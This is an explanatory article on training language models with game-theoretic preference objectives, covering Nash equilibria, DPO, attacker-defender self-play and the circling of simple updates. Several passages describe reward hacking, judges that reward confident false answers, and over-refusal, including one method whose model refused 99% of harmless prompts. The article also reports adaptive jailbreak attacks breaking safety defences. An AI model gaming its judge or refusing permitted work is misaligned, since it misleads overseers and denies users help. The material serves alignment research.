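# Training competing language models with game-theoretic preference objectives: equilibrium, stability and robustness

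## Language models as players in a game

Game-theoretic preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) compares two outputs, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the winner more probable. The methods are game-theoretic because the competing output comes from an opponent, either a second model or a copy of the model being trained, which may itself be learning. This training can produce a model that withstands opponents it has never faced, or one that is only better at beating those it trained with, and much of the research is about how to distinguish these outcomes.

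### Policies, judges and the reference policy

Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. Viewed this way, the model is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A designer normally writes the rule that sets the reward, but this is hard for a goal like helpfulness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where a written rule went wrong because agents exploited flaws in a simulator or quit a game early to escape a penalty. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written rule with people's judgements, often about which output is better. People can make these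 judgements even if they couldn't produce a good output themselves.

Asking a person about every output would be too slow, so most training runs use a model as the judge, either one fitted to human comparisons or a general language model with written instructions. Such judges make mistakes, and a training algorithm that searches for highly rated outputs will find some of those mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses this kind of search to improve labeling. It trains policies to look for comparisons on which the judge may have the preference backwards, so that people can label those cases. Human preferences are unavailable while the policies train, so the method uses disagreement among several preference models as a proxy for error.

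A common safeguard is to hold the policy close to a reference policy, usually the model from which this stage of training starts. In the standard set-up, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, training maximises

average R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that were improbable under the reference. The penalty has two purposes. A reward model is accurate only on outputs resembling those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region. It also preserves variety, where an unpenalised policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring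 answer. A game in which the players pay this penalty is a regularised game.

### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs some assumption about where they come from. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden score R and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores (the input x is left out here for brevity):

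P(y beats y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea. A single score per output cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

RLHF in its original form fits a reward model to the comparisons, then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, optimises the same objective in one stage.

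1. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form: π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which is impractical.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the score through the policy: R(y) = β log[π_best(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.
3. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels: P(y beats y′) = σ(β log[π_best(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π_best(y′)/π_ref(y′)]).
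4. Put the model under training, π, in the place of π_best and make the observed winners as likely as possible. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, this gives the loss −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

If the model starts out identical to the reference, both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers the probability of the loser. Updates are largest for pairs that the model's implied scores rank incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

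DPO as first published learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons. In a game, the players have to generate the pairs, so developers use an online version. In each round, the current models write new outputs, the judge picks winners, and training updates the weights using the loss. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains both an attacking and a defending model with losses of this kind.

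### Equilibrium and exploitability

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. In the preference game, each player submits a response, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure with only three possible responses. The entries below give the row player's chance of winning, with a tie counted as one half.

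| Row player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | ½ |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent, such as paper against someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices in the table is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by switching. The equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which choose at random with set probabilities. If both players choose each option a third of the time, every reply scores exactly one half on average, so neither gains by switching. The idea applies easily to language models because a policy that samples its outputs is already a mixed strategy.

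Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. In the preference game, it is the best possible opponent's win rate minus one half. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 50 percentage points. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each does better, but an opponent who always chooses paper still scores 62.5%, so the exploitability is 12.5 points. The equal mixture has an exploitability of zero. Many papers instead report a duality gap, which is the most any opponent can score against the policy minus the least the policy can score against any opponent. Under the definition in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the gap in a preference game is twice the exploitability.

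The two players' win probabilities always add up to one, so whatever one gains the other loses. Subtracting one half from each makes them add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the game without a penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including those that never appeared in training. This guarantee holds only when wins are decided by the judge that defines the payoffs.

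In a non-zero-sum game, the players' payoffs can rise or fall together. Equilibrium is defined as in a zero-sum game: if U_i is the payoff of player i, then U_i(own equilibrium policy, others' equilibrium policies) must be at least U_i(any other own policy, others' equilibrium policies). But an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff against every opponent, since an opponent may make the player worse off by departing from the equilibrium, even if doing so lowers the opponent's own payoff. This matters for safety training, where Paulus and colleagues argue that attack and defence are not exact opposites. If the attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, the attacker wins whenever the defender produces gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. They therefore give the attacker a separate objective.

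### When the opponent is learning too

Ordinary training has a fixed target, but with a second learner "the learning target moves" (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, 2017). *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, and the two may keep adapting to each other. A player's average payoff can change even when its own policy stays the same, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning no longer hold, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out formally.

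Training curves are hard to interpret when the opponent is also learning. If a defender's loss falls steadily, the defender may have learned to handle difficult attacks, or the attacker may have drifted into easy ones. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. In self-play, where a model trains against itself or its earlier versions, a model that always faces an exact copy of itself wins half the time throughout training, however much it improves.

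Changing the judge also makes rewards harder to interpret. When Paulus and colleagues replaced a judge that compares two responses with one that scores each response separately, both players' validation rewards looked better. However, the defender's rate of harmful answers on one standard set of harmful requests rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They explain that the reward curves were misleading because each came from a different judge.

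Freezing the opponent would restore a stable target, but Cai and colleagues point out that a policy optimised against a fixed opponent has no guarantee against stronger ones. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from text summarisation. A policy trained solely against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time, but it won only 21% of comparisons against a policy trained by self-play and 15% against an RLHF policy. The self-play policy beat the starting model 98% of the time. These figures come from a single task, with another language model as judge and without separate tuning of each method, so they are weak evidence for any ranking of methods. They do show that a high win rate against one familiar opponent may be a poor guide to performance against others.

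### Three kinds of contest

In the simplest contest, a model plays against copies of itself. Both players answer the same ordinary prompt under the same rules, and the judge picks the better answer. The developer uses the opponent only to help produce one policy whose answers compare well with those of any alternative.

In a game between an attacker and a defender, the attacker writes an input meant to cause a failure, and the defender sees that input before answering. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a zero-sum game in which a reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1. The defender maximises the average score and the attacker minimises it. One model plays both roles, rewriting seed requests as the attacker and then answering them as the defender. Some of the seeds are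 harmless requests that only look dangerous, because without them the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues train the two roles together because, they argue, an attacker and a defender trained in isolation overfit to each other's particular flaws.

The third kind consists of rivals competing for an audience or a win. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the model writes sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personas choose between two versions. During training, the same model writes both versions, and the one the majority prefers becomes a training example. The mechanics therefore resemble self-play, but here winning is itself the goal. Any share of the audience that one rival gains is lost to the other, but the contest also affects people whose interests appear in neither payoff, such as a customer who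 buys because of a false claim.

### Measuring robustness

The basic measure for defenders is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer. It depends on who decides what counts as harmful and on how many attempts the attacker gets, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable. In one test by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker wrote ten prompts per request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked.

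A model's measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack responds to the model under test. A fixed list of prompts tests only attacks that have already been written, while an adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defender. The strongest defender that Paulus and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 4.7% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The rate was 7.2% under PAIR and 10.0% under TAP, two adaptive methods that write readable prompts, and 25.3% under GCG, an optimisation method that needs access to the model's internals. The gap can be much wider. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

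A model can also have a low attack success rate because it tends to refuse requests of any kind. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for the problem, attributed it to models reacting to individual words and phrases. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods that reduced attack success to a similar level. The original model refused 53% of harmless prompts that look toxic. One method raised this to 66% and the other to 99%, so the second model had hardly learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

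General ability needs to be tested separately, usually on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, because a model that can no longer answer well will also give less help with harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues stopped training at step 30, after which the model began to lose ability. A robustness figure therefore depends on when training stopped as well as on the method.

The closest measure of robustness is performance against opponents that took no part in training. In a preference game, exploitability would measure robustness conclusively, but computing it requires finding the best possible opponent among all language-model policies, which is itself a hard training problem. Any opponent that researchers actually train gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In practice, the case for a more robust defender requires evidence that unfamiliar adaptive attackers succeed less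 often and that over-refusal and general ability are roughly unchanged. An attacker that breaks more models has become more adversarial, which is useful for testing, but its success doesn't measure its own resistance to attack.

The same caution applies when models compete as rivals. El and Zou measure success as the trained model's win rate over the untrained one, which reflects only how well it competes. A false claim that persuades the audience counts as a win, so they also use another language model to check for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content.

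## The preference game and what its equilibrium rewards

RLHF and DPO assume that one hidden score per response explains every comparison. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, drops this assumption. It trains a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats under this model.

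### The payoff and its equilibrium

The payoff of policy π against policy π′ is its average win rate:

P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′ | x), with prompts x from a fixed distribution, y from π and y′ from π′

The preference model has to be antisymmetric, meaning that P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one. The objective is the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the π that maximises [the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

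That worst-case win rate is one half. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the opponent can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. With finitely many responses, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that the guarantee equals the limit, so v = 1 − v and v = ½. When both players use π*, they are in a Nash equilibrium. There may be several equilibria. For example, if the judge is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium.

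The regularised version charges each player for moving away from the reference policy:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. A player's win rate is linear in its own probabilities, and subtracting the KL term makes the payoff strictly concave, so there is only one best response to each opposing strategy. In a zero-sum game, a strategy from one equilibrium is also a best response to the opponent's strategy in any other. Two different equilibria would therefore mean two best responses to some opposing strategy, which strict concavity rules out.

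The equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*) / τ) / Z

This is the formula for the penalised RLHF optimum, with the win rate against π* in place of the reward. Since π* appears on both sides, the formula doesn't give π* directly, and training has to approach it by repeated updates such as Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues propose.

### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the judge's preferences are P(A beats B) = 0.9, P(B beats C) = 0.6 and P(C beats A) = 0.7.

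| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over the other two | Against the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate in the data. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the fit must rank A first, C second and B last. Under the fitted scores, A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 53% of the time and C beats B 63% of the time. These rates give the correct averages but reverse the majority preference in two of the three pairs. Without a penalty, a policy trained on these scores always answers A.

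The unregularised equilibrium is a mixture against which every response scores the same. For a cycle of three there is a shortcut: weight each response by the margin in the comparison between the other two. B beats C by 0.1 more than one half, C beats A by 0.2 and A beats B by 0.4. The weights of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each response then has an expected win rate of one half against the mixture:

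- A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 7 = 3.5 / 7
- B: (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6) / 7 = 3.5 / 7
- C: (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5 / 7

Any mixture of the three also scores one half, so no rival can do better.

Against an opponent that picks uniformly among the three responses, always answering A is the best policy. It wins 57% of the time (counting a tie with itself as half a win), while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. But an opponent that knows the policy always answers A can answer C and win 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives up seven percentage points against the uniform opponent to remove this weakness. It plays B twice as often as A, despite B's low average win rate, because B is the only response that beats C.

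The Bradley–Terry ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the data. If only one sampled response in ten were B, and A and C split the rest evenly, C would win 58% of its comparisons and A 45%. The same fitting procedure would then rank C first, although nobody's preferences had changed. The equilibrium would not change, because it depends only on the pairwise probabilities. In practice the equilibrium's advantage is smaller, since a preference model is also most accurate where it has the most data.

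### How much depends on cycles

Preferences can form a cycle across a group even when each judge is consistent. If three equally large groups of judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A judge with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every judge had a fixed ranking, the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. In the table they add up to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because they look at length in one pair and accuracy in another.

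Cycles may be rare in practice. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined PairRM, a judge that scores two responses jointly, on real model outputs. Only 1.4% of triples of responses formed a cycle, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit differed from the judge's probabilities by about three percentage points on average. These results cover only one judge, but they suggest that the textbook argument for the equilibrium applies to a small share of cases.

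The two objectives can also disagree when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. The equilibrium always plays X, because X beats each alternative more than half the time. A Bradley–Terry model fit to balanced data ranks Y first, because Y's average win rate is 70% and X's is 55%. X isn't obviously the better answer, since only a narrow majority favors it over Y.

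Munos and colleagues give another case in which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, but maximizing the average score and maximizing the probability of winning favor different policies. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint makes the policy choose the first twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses earns the highest average score, 0.73 against 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response beats that mixture with probability 50/99. A strong KL penalty can create constraints of this kind.

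### The case for the equilibrium and its limits

Munos and colleagues favour the equilibrium for its stability as well as its guarantee against unfamiliar rivals. They describe three types of annotator judging three responses. Each type has one strong preference, and their combined preferences form a cycle. The reward-maximising policy always picks the first response when one type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always picks the second when that type's share rises slightly above a third. The equilibrium policy picks each response close to a third of the time in both cases.

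The equilibrium changes smoothly only while no majority preference reverses. In the A, B, C example, lowering P(B beats C) from 0.6 to 0.51 gives an equilibrium with probabilities of 2% on A, 33% on B and 66% on C. At 0.49, C beats both alternatives and gets all the probability, so a change of two percentage points in one estimate moves about a third of the probability.

The KL penalty weakens the guarantee too. In the regularised game, π* is unbeaten after penalties, which gives

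P(π* beats π′) ≥ ½ − τ · [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

A rival far from the reference policy can therefore win more than half of the actual comparisons. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks A, B and C equally often, the regularised equilibrium policy picks them about 28%, 20% and 52% of the time, and a rival that always answers C beats it 54% of the time. Whether this is a defect depends on the penalty's purpose. If the judge is unreliable far from the reference policy, the rival's advantage may not be real.

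### Smith consistency

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use voting theory to describe which responses the equilibrium selects. They study the game without a KL penalty, assume that no two responses tie, and allow the payoff to be any function Ψ of the win probability. One response beats another if more than half of people prefer it. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it outputs the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

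When there is no such winner, the natural substitute is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the example, the Smith set is A, B and C. A response D that lost to each of them by 49% to 51% would be outside it. A method is Smith consistent if its equilibrium policies put all their probability on responses in the Smith set.

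Shi and colleagues find exact conditions on the payoff:

- Condorcet consistency holds if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.
- If Ψ is continuous at ½, Smith consistency holds if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.

The raw win probability, Ψ(t) = t, meets both conditions. In this case, every equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival, which implies that it puts all its probability inside the Smith set. If it put all its probability outside the set, a rival that plays any member of the set would beat it more than half the time. If it put some probability inside and some outside, a rival could use the inside part alone, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. This rival would tie with the inside part, which it copies, and beat the outside part, so it would win more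 than half the time overall.

The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), is also Smith consistent, and it equals the difference in reward between two responses when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the example, it changes the equilibrium from 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 (14%, 29% and 57%) to about 12%, 25% and 64%. The same three responses remain in the equilibrium, but their probabilities depend on the designer's choice of payoff, so these probabilities do not measure how good each response is.

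These results imply that the equilibrium is robust to some errors by the judge. A learned preference model can distort every probability and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets each majority right and treats a response as tied with itself. Smith consistency also requires the probabilities from the two orders of presentation to add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee this. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders would restore the symmetry but double the number of calls.

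### Preference matching

Smith consistency does not depend on the size of the minority. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the unregularised equilibrium policy always gives the first response. Under preference matching, a criterion that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy would instead give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. For Bradley–Terry preferences with scores R(y), the matching policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(R(y)).

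Shi and colleagues prove that no reasonable payoff in the unpenalised game achieves this. They require the payoff to be a constant C when both players give the same response and f(π_i/π_j) otherwise, where π_i and π_j are the target probabilities of the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio is exactly what can be learned from pairwise comparisons. The function f must be smooth, and neither f nor C may depend on the target policy or on the number of responses n. The target must also be the only equilibrium.

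1. If a policy that uses every response is the only equilibrium, every response the opponent could give must do equally well against it.
2. These equalities must hold for every target. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes both sides of each equality, and comparing the changes forces f into the form f(u) = a log u + b + c/u.
3. Putting this form back into the equalities gives a = 0 and C = b − c(n − 1).
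4. C cannot depend on n, so c = 0 and every payoff is the same constant. Every policy is then an equilibrium, so the target isn't the only one.

The theorem limits the claim that the equilibrium respects diversity. The equilibrium mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but disagreement among people is not enough to make it mix. The theorem doesn't extend to the regularised game. With Bradley–Terry preferences, a log-odds payoff, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the regularised equilibrium is proportional to exp(R(y)), which is the matching policy. This is a special case, because a real reference model is far from uniform, but it shows that the penalty can produce diversity that the payoff alone can't.

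### A follower that sees the leader's answer

In Nash learning the players choose at the same time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have them move in turn. A leader π answers the prompt with y, and a follower ω reads both the prompt and y before giving its own answer y′. Games with this order of moves are called Stackelberg games. The objective is

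max over π, min over ω of: average of [P(y beats y′) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With both penalties positive and a reference policy that gives every response some probability, the solution is unique. Without penalties, the leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower responds to the leader's actual answer. In the A, B, C example, the follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B, so the leader wins 30% of the time with A, 10% with B and 40% with C. The leader therefore always plays C and loses 60% of comparisons with the follower. This objective does not guarantee a win rate of one half, but it produces a definite answer and a second model that can improve on it.

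The follower is useful when a user can ask for another attempt. For a user whose favourite is A in the cycle above, with three equal groups, independent samples from the Nash equilibrium include A with probability 56% after two attempts and 70% after three. If a follower always gives the response that beats the previous one, the probability is 67% after two attempts and 100% after three, because three attempts cover every response in the cycle.

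Pásztor and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a preference model as the judge. The leader tied with a policy trained by a version of Nash-MD (50.3%), and the follower beat that policy 59.4% of the time. Having a first answer to improve on doesn't explain the follower's advantage by itself, because when the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, the judge preferred the new version only 49.3% of the time. The gain therefore seems to come from training the model to revise. There is little sign that the leader's first answers are better than the Nash policy's.

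### Errors in the preferences

Two other approaches keep the policy's task the same and add an adversary that alters the preferences. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, let the adversary shift the training comparisons:

max over π, min over Q within distance ε of the data: average over (y_w, y_l) from Q of log σ(R_π(y_w) − R_π(y_l))

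Here R_π is the score implied by the policy, as in DPO, and ε limits the average distance the adversary can move the data points. The objective still assumes a Bradley–Terry score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. It is meant for noisy labels, especially labels the model produces itself. Chu and colleagues derive a bound, proportional to ε, on regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the shifted data. They also claim that DPO's regret must grow with any sufficiently large shift, but this can't be right as stated, because a shift that leaves the DPO policy optimal causes no regret. Their algorithm also treats the maximum of several straight lines as concave when it is convex, so the theorem they use to find the worst-case data doesn't apply as they describe.

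The experiments started with 2,000 human-labelled comparisons and used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to label the rest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, the length-corrected win rate was 9.0% for DPO on the human labels alone and 24.4% for the full method. Most of the gain came from self-labelling, which reached 19.8% without the adversary (ε = 0). Adding the adversary raised the win rate by almost five points at ε = 0.01 but not at all at ε = 0.1. The benchmark measures ordinary answer quality, so the result is evidence of better training on noisy labels but doesn't test the guarantee against shifted preferences.

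Ahmed and colleagues return to general preferences and let the adversary change the pairwise probabilities themselves. They call the problem "fragile consensus": a policy can depend on majorities so slim that they may be noise. The objective is

max over π, min over π′, min over p within ρ of the estimate: P_p(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

where P_p is the win rate under the altered probabilities p. The budget ρ limits the sum, over all pairs, of the KL divergence between the altered and estimated probabilities. In the A, B, C example, erasing B's majority over C costs 0.02, erasing C's majority over A costs 0.09 and erasing A's majority over B costs 0.51. An adversary with a budget of 0.05 can reverse only the first. Setting the penalties aside, the solution's worst-case win rate is a guarantee that holds for every set of preferences within the budget, though it may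 be below one half.

Finding the worst rival and the worst preferences together is intractable in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier proxy game that penalizes the adversary for each change it makes. They prove that the average policy over a training run approaches the robust optimum, up to an error that includes a term of at least ρ/(4τ). In their small test games, where τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, that term is at least 1, which is the whole range of a win rate. A further technical condition removes the term. They state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

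The measured gains are more modest but fairly consistent. In 60 test games with three responses each, robust training improved the worst-case payoff in every game when training and testing used the same budget, by 0.016 to 0.049 on average. Policies trained with ρ = 0.2 or 0.4 were too cautious when the actual perturbation was only 0.05, and did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium policy. In a summarisation task, three language models that had taken no part in training compared robust and Nash-trained summaries. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six configurations and 49% in the sixth. Among these variants, this is the most direct evidence that a gain can carry over to a different judge, although each comparison involved a single rival and nobody searched for the strongest one.

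### From unbeaten to good

A policy that is unbeaten on average can still give poor answers. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives B two times in seven, although 90% of judges would have preferred A. The guarantee covers only the policy's average performance against the available responses, so the policy would still be unbeaten if all three responses were false.

A systematic error by the judge is more serious. Suppose the judge favours confident claims so strongly that one false answer beats every honest one. That answer is then the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent method always returns it. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. Doing so can avoid errors that come from reducing preferences to a single score, but it can't correct errors in the preferences themselves. Robust Nash alignment helps with slim majorities but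 offers little protection here, since even reversing a 90% preference requires a larger change than the largest budget in the test games allows.

Pásztor and colleagues report a case in which the model whose answers a preference judge liked better was worse at following instructions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify. The follower beat the leader on AlpacaEval, 44.6% to 35.0%, but followed 61.9% of the instructions on IFEval, compared with 71.7% for the leader and 67.5% for the original model. The follower's longer prompt may explain much of this gap, because the original model also fell to 59.9% when it had to revise an earlier answer.

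"Robust" also has a narrow meaning in this game. The opponent answers the same prompt but never chooses it, so an unbeaten policy may still fail when an attacker writes the prompt. An exact equilibrium policy is unbeaten on each prompt in the training distribution, but a neural network shares its weights across prompts, so training may leave it losing on rare prompts if that improves its results on common ones. Even an exact equilibrium guarantees nothing about prompts outside the distribution.

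## Why simple updates circle, and which updates converge

A simple way to seek the equilibrium is to repeatedly raise the probability of responses that beat the current policy. When preferences form a cycle, the policy then circles the equilibrium and gradually moves away from it.

### Circling in a three-way cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. By symmetry, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. The multiplicative-weights update, also known as online mirror descent, is

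π_next(y) = π(y) · exp(η · [P(y beats π) − ½]) / Z

where η is the step size. Start from a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 45% and C 55%. With η = 5, the update multiplies their probabilities by 1, 0.78 and 1.28. The results add up to 1.016, and dividing by that number gives 49%, 19% and 32%. Further steps give the following run.

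| Step | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium | Exploitability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.057 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 49% | 19% | 32% | 0.072 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 43% | 16% | 42% | 0.094 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 32% | 15% | 53% | 0.124 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 9% | 40% | 51% | 0.232 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 0.403 | 13.0 |
| 12 | 66% | 31% | 3% | 0.634 | 7.1 |

C replaces A as the favourite, B replaces C, and then A returns with a larger share than it had at the start. Each policy beats the one just before it because the update favours the responses that beat that policy. The policy at step 12 beats the one from step 9 in 58% of comparisons but wins only 46% against the one from step 3. A developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see constant progress.

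### Why the distance cannot shrink

The distance in the table is KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the equilibrium policy and π is the current one. The proof that this distance cannot shrink applies to an interior equilibrium, which gives every response a nonzero probability.

1. Taking logarithms of the update gives log π_next(y) = log π(y) + η[P(y beats π) − ½] − log Z.
2. Averaging over π* gives KL(π* ‖ π_next) = KL(π* ‖ π) − η[P(π* beats π) − ½] + log Z.
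3. Every response in an interior equilibrium scores exactly one half against π*. Any policy π therefore scores one half too, and the middle term vanishes.
4. Z is the average over π of exp(η[P(y beats π) − ½]). Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So log Z ≥ η[P(π beats π) − ½], which is zero because a policy ties with itself.

If π gives every response some probability, log Z is zero only when all responses have the same win rate against π, in which case π is already an equilibrium. For any other such π, the KL distance grows. A smaller step slows this growth but does not reverse it. Near the equilibrium in the example, the distance grows by about a third per step at η = 5 and by a third of one per cent at η = 0.5.

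The argument fails when one response beats all the others. The equilibrium policy then gives only that response, P(π* beats π) is above one half, and the middle term pulls the policy towards the equilibrium. With a small enough step, this pull outweighs log Z and the update converges. If cycles are as rare as Ahmed and colleagues found with PairRM, circling may affect few prompts.

### Why the average converges, and what it costs

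The average of all the policies along the way can converge even while the current policy circles, because the excess of A in one part of the turn offsets the shortage in another. The logarithms from the proof give a bound. Add up the first equation over T steps for a single response y, starting from a policy that gives n responses equal probability:

η · [sum over t of (P(y beats π_t) − ½)] ≤ log n + T · η²/8

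The log n term appears because y's probability starts at 1/n and can rise to at most one. The other term comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which limits log Z to η²/8 when payoffs lie in a range of length one. Dividing by ηT makes the left side y's win rate against the average policy, minus one half. The average policy's exploitability is therefore at most log n/(ηT) + η/8, or √(log n/(2T)) with the best choice of η.

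In the run above, the average of the policies from step 0 to step 12 assigns probabilities of about 30%, 40% and 31% to A, B and C. Its exploitability is 1.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the final policy.

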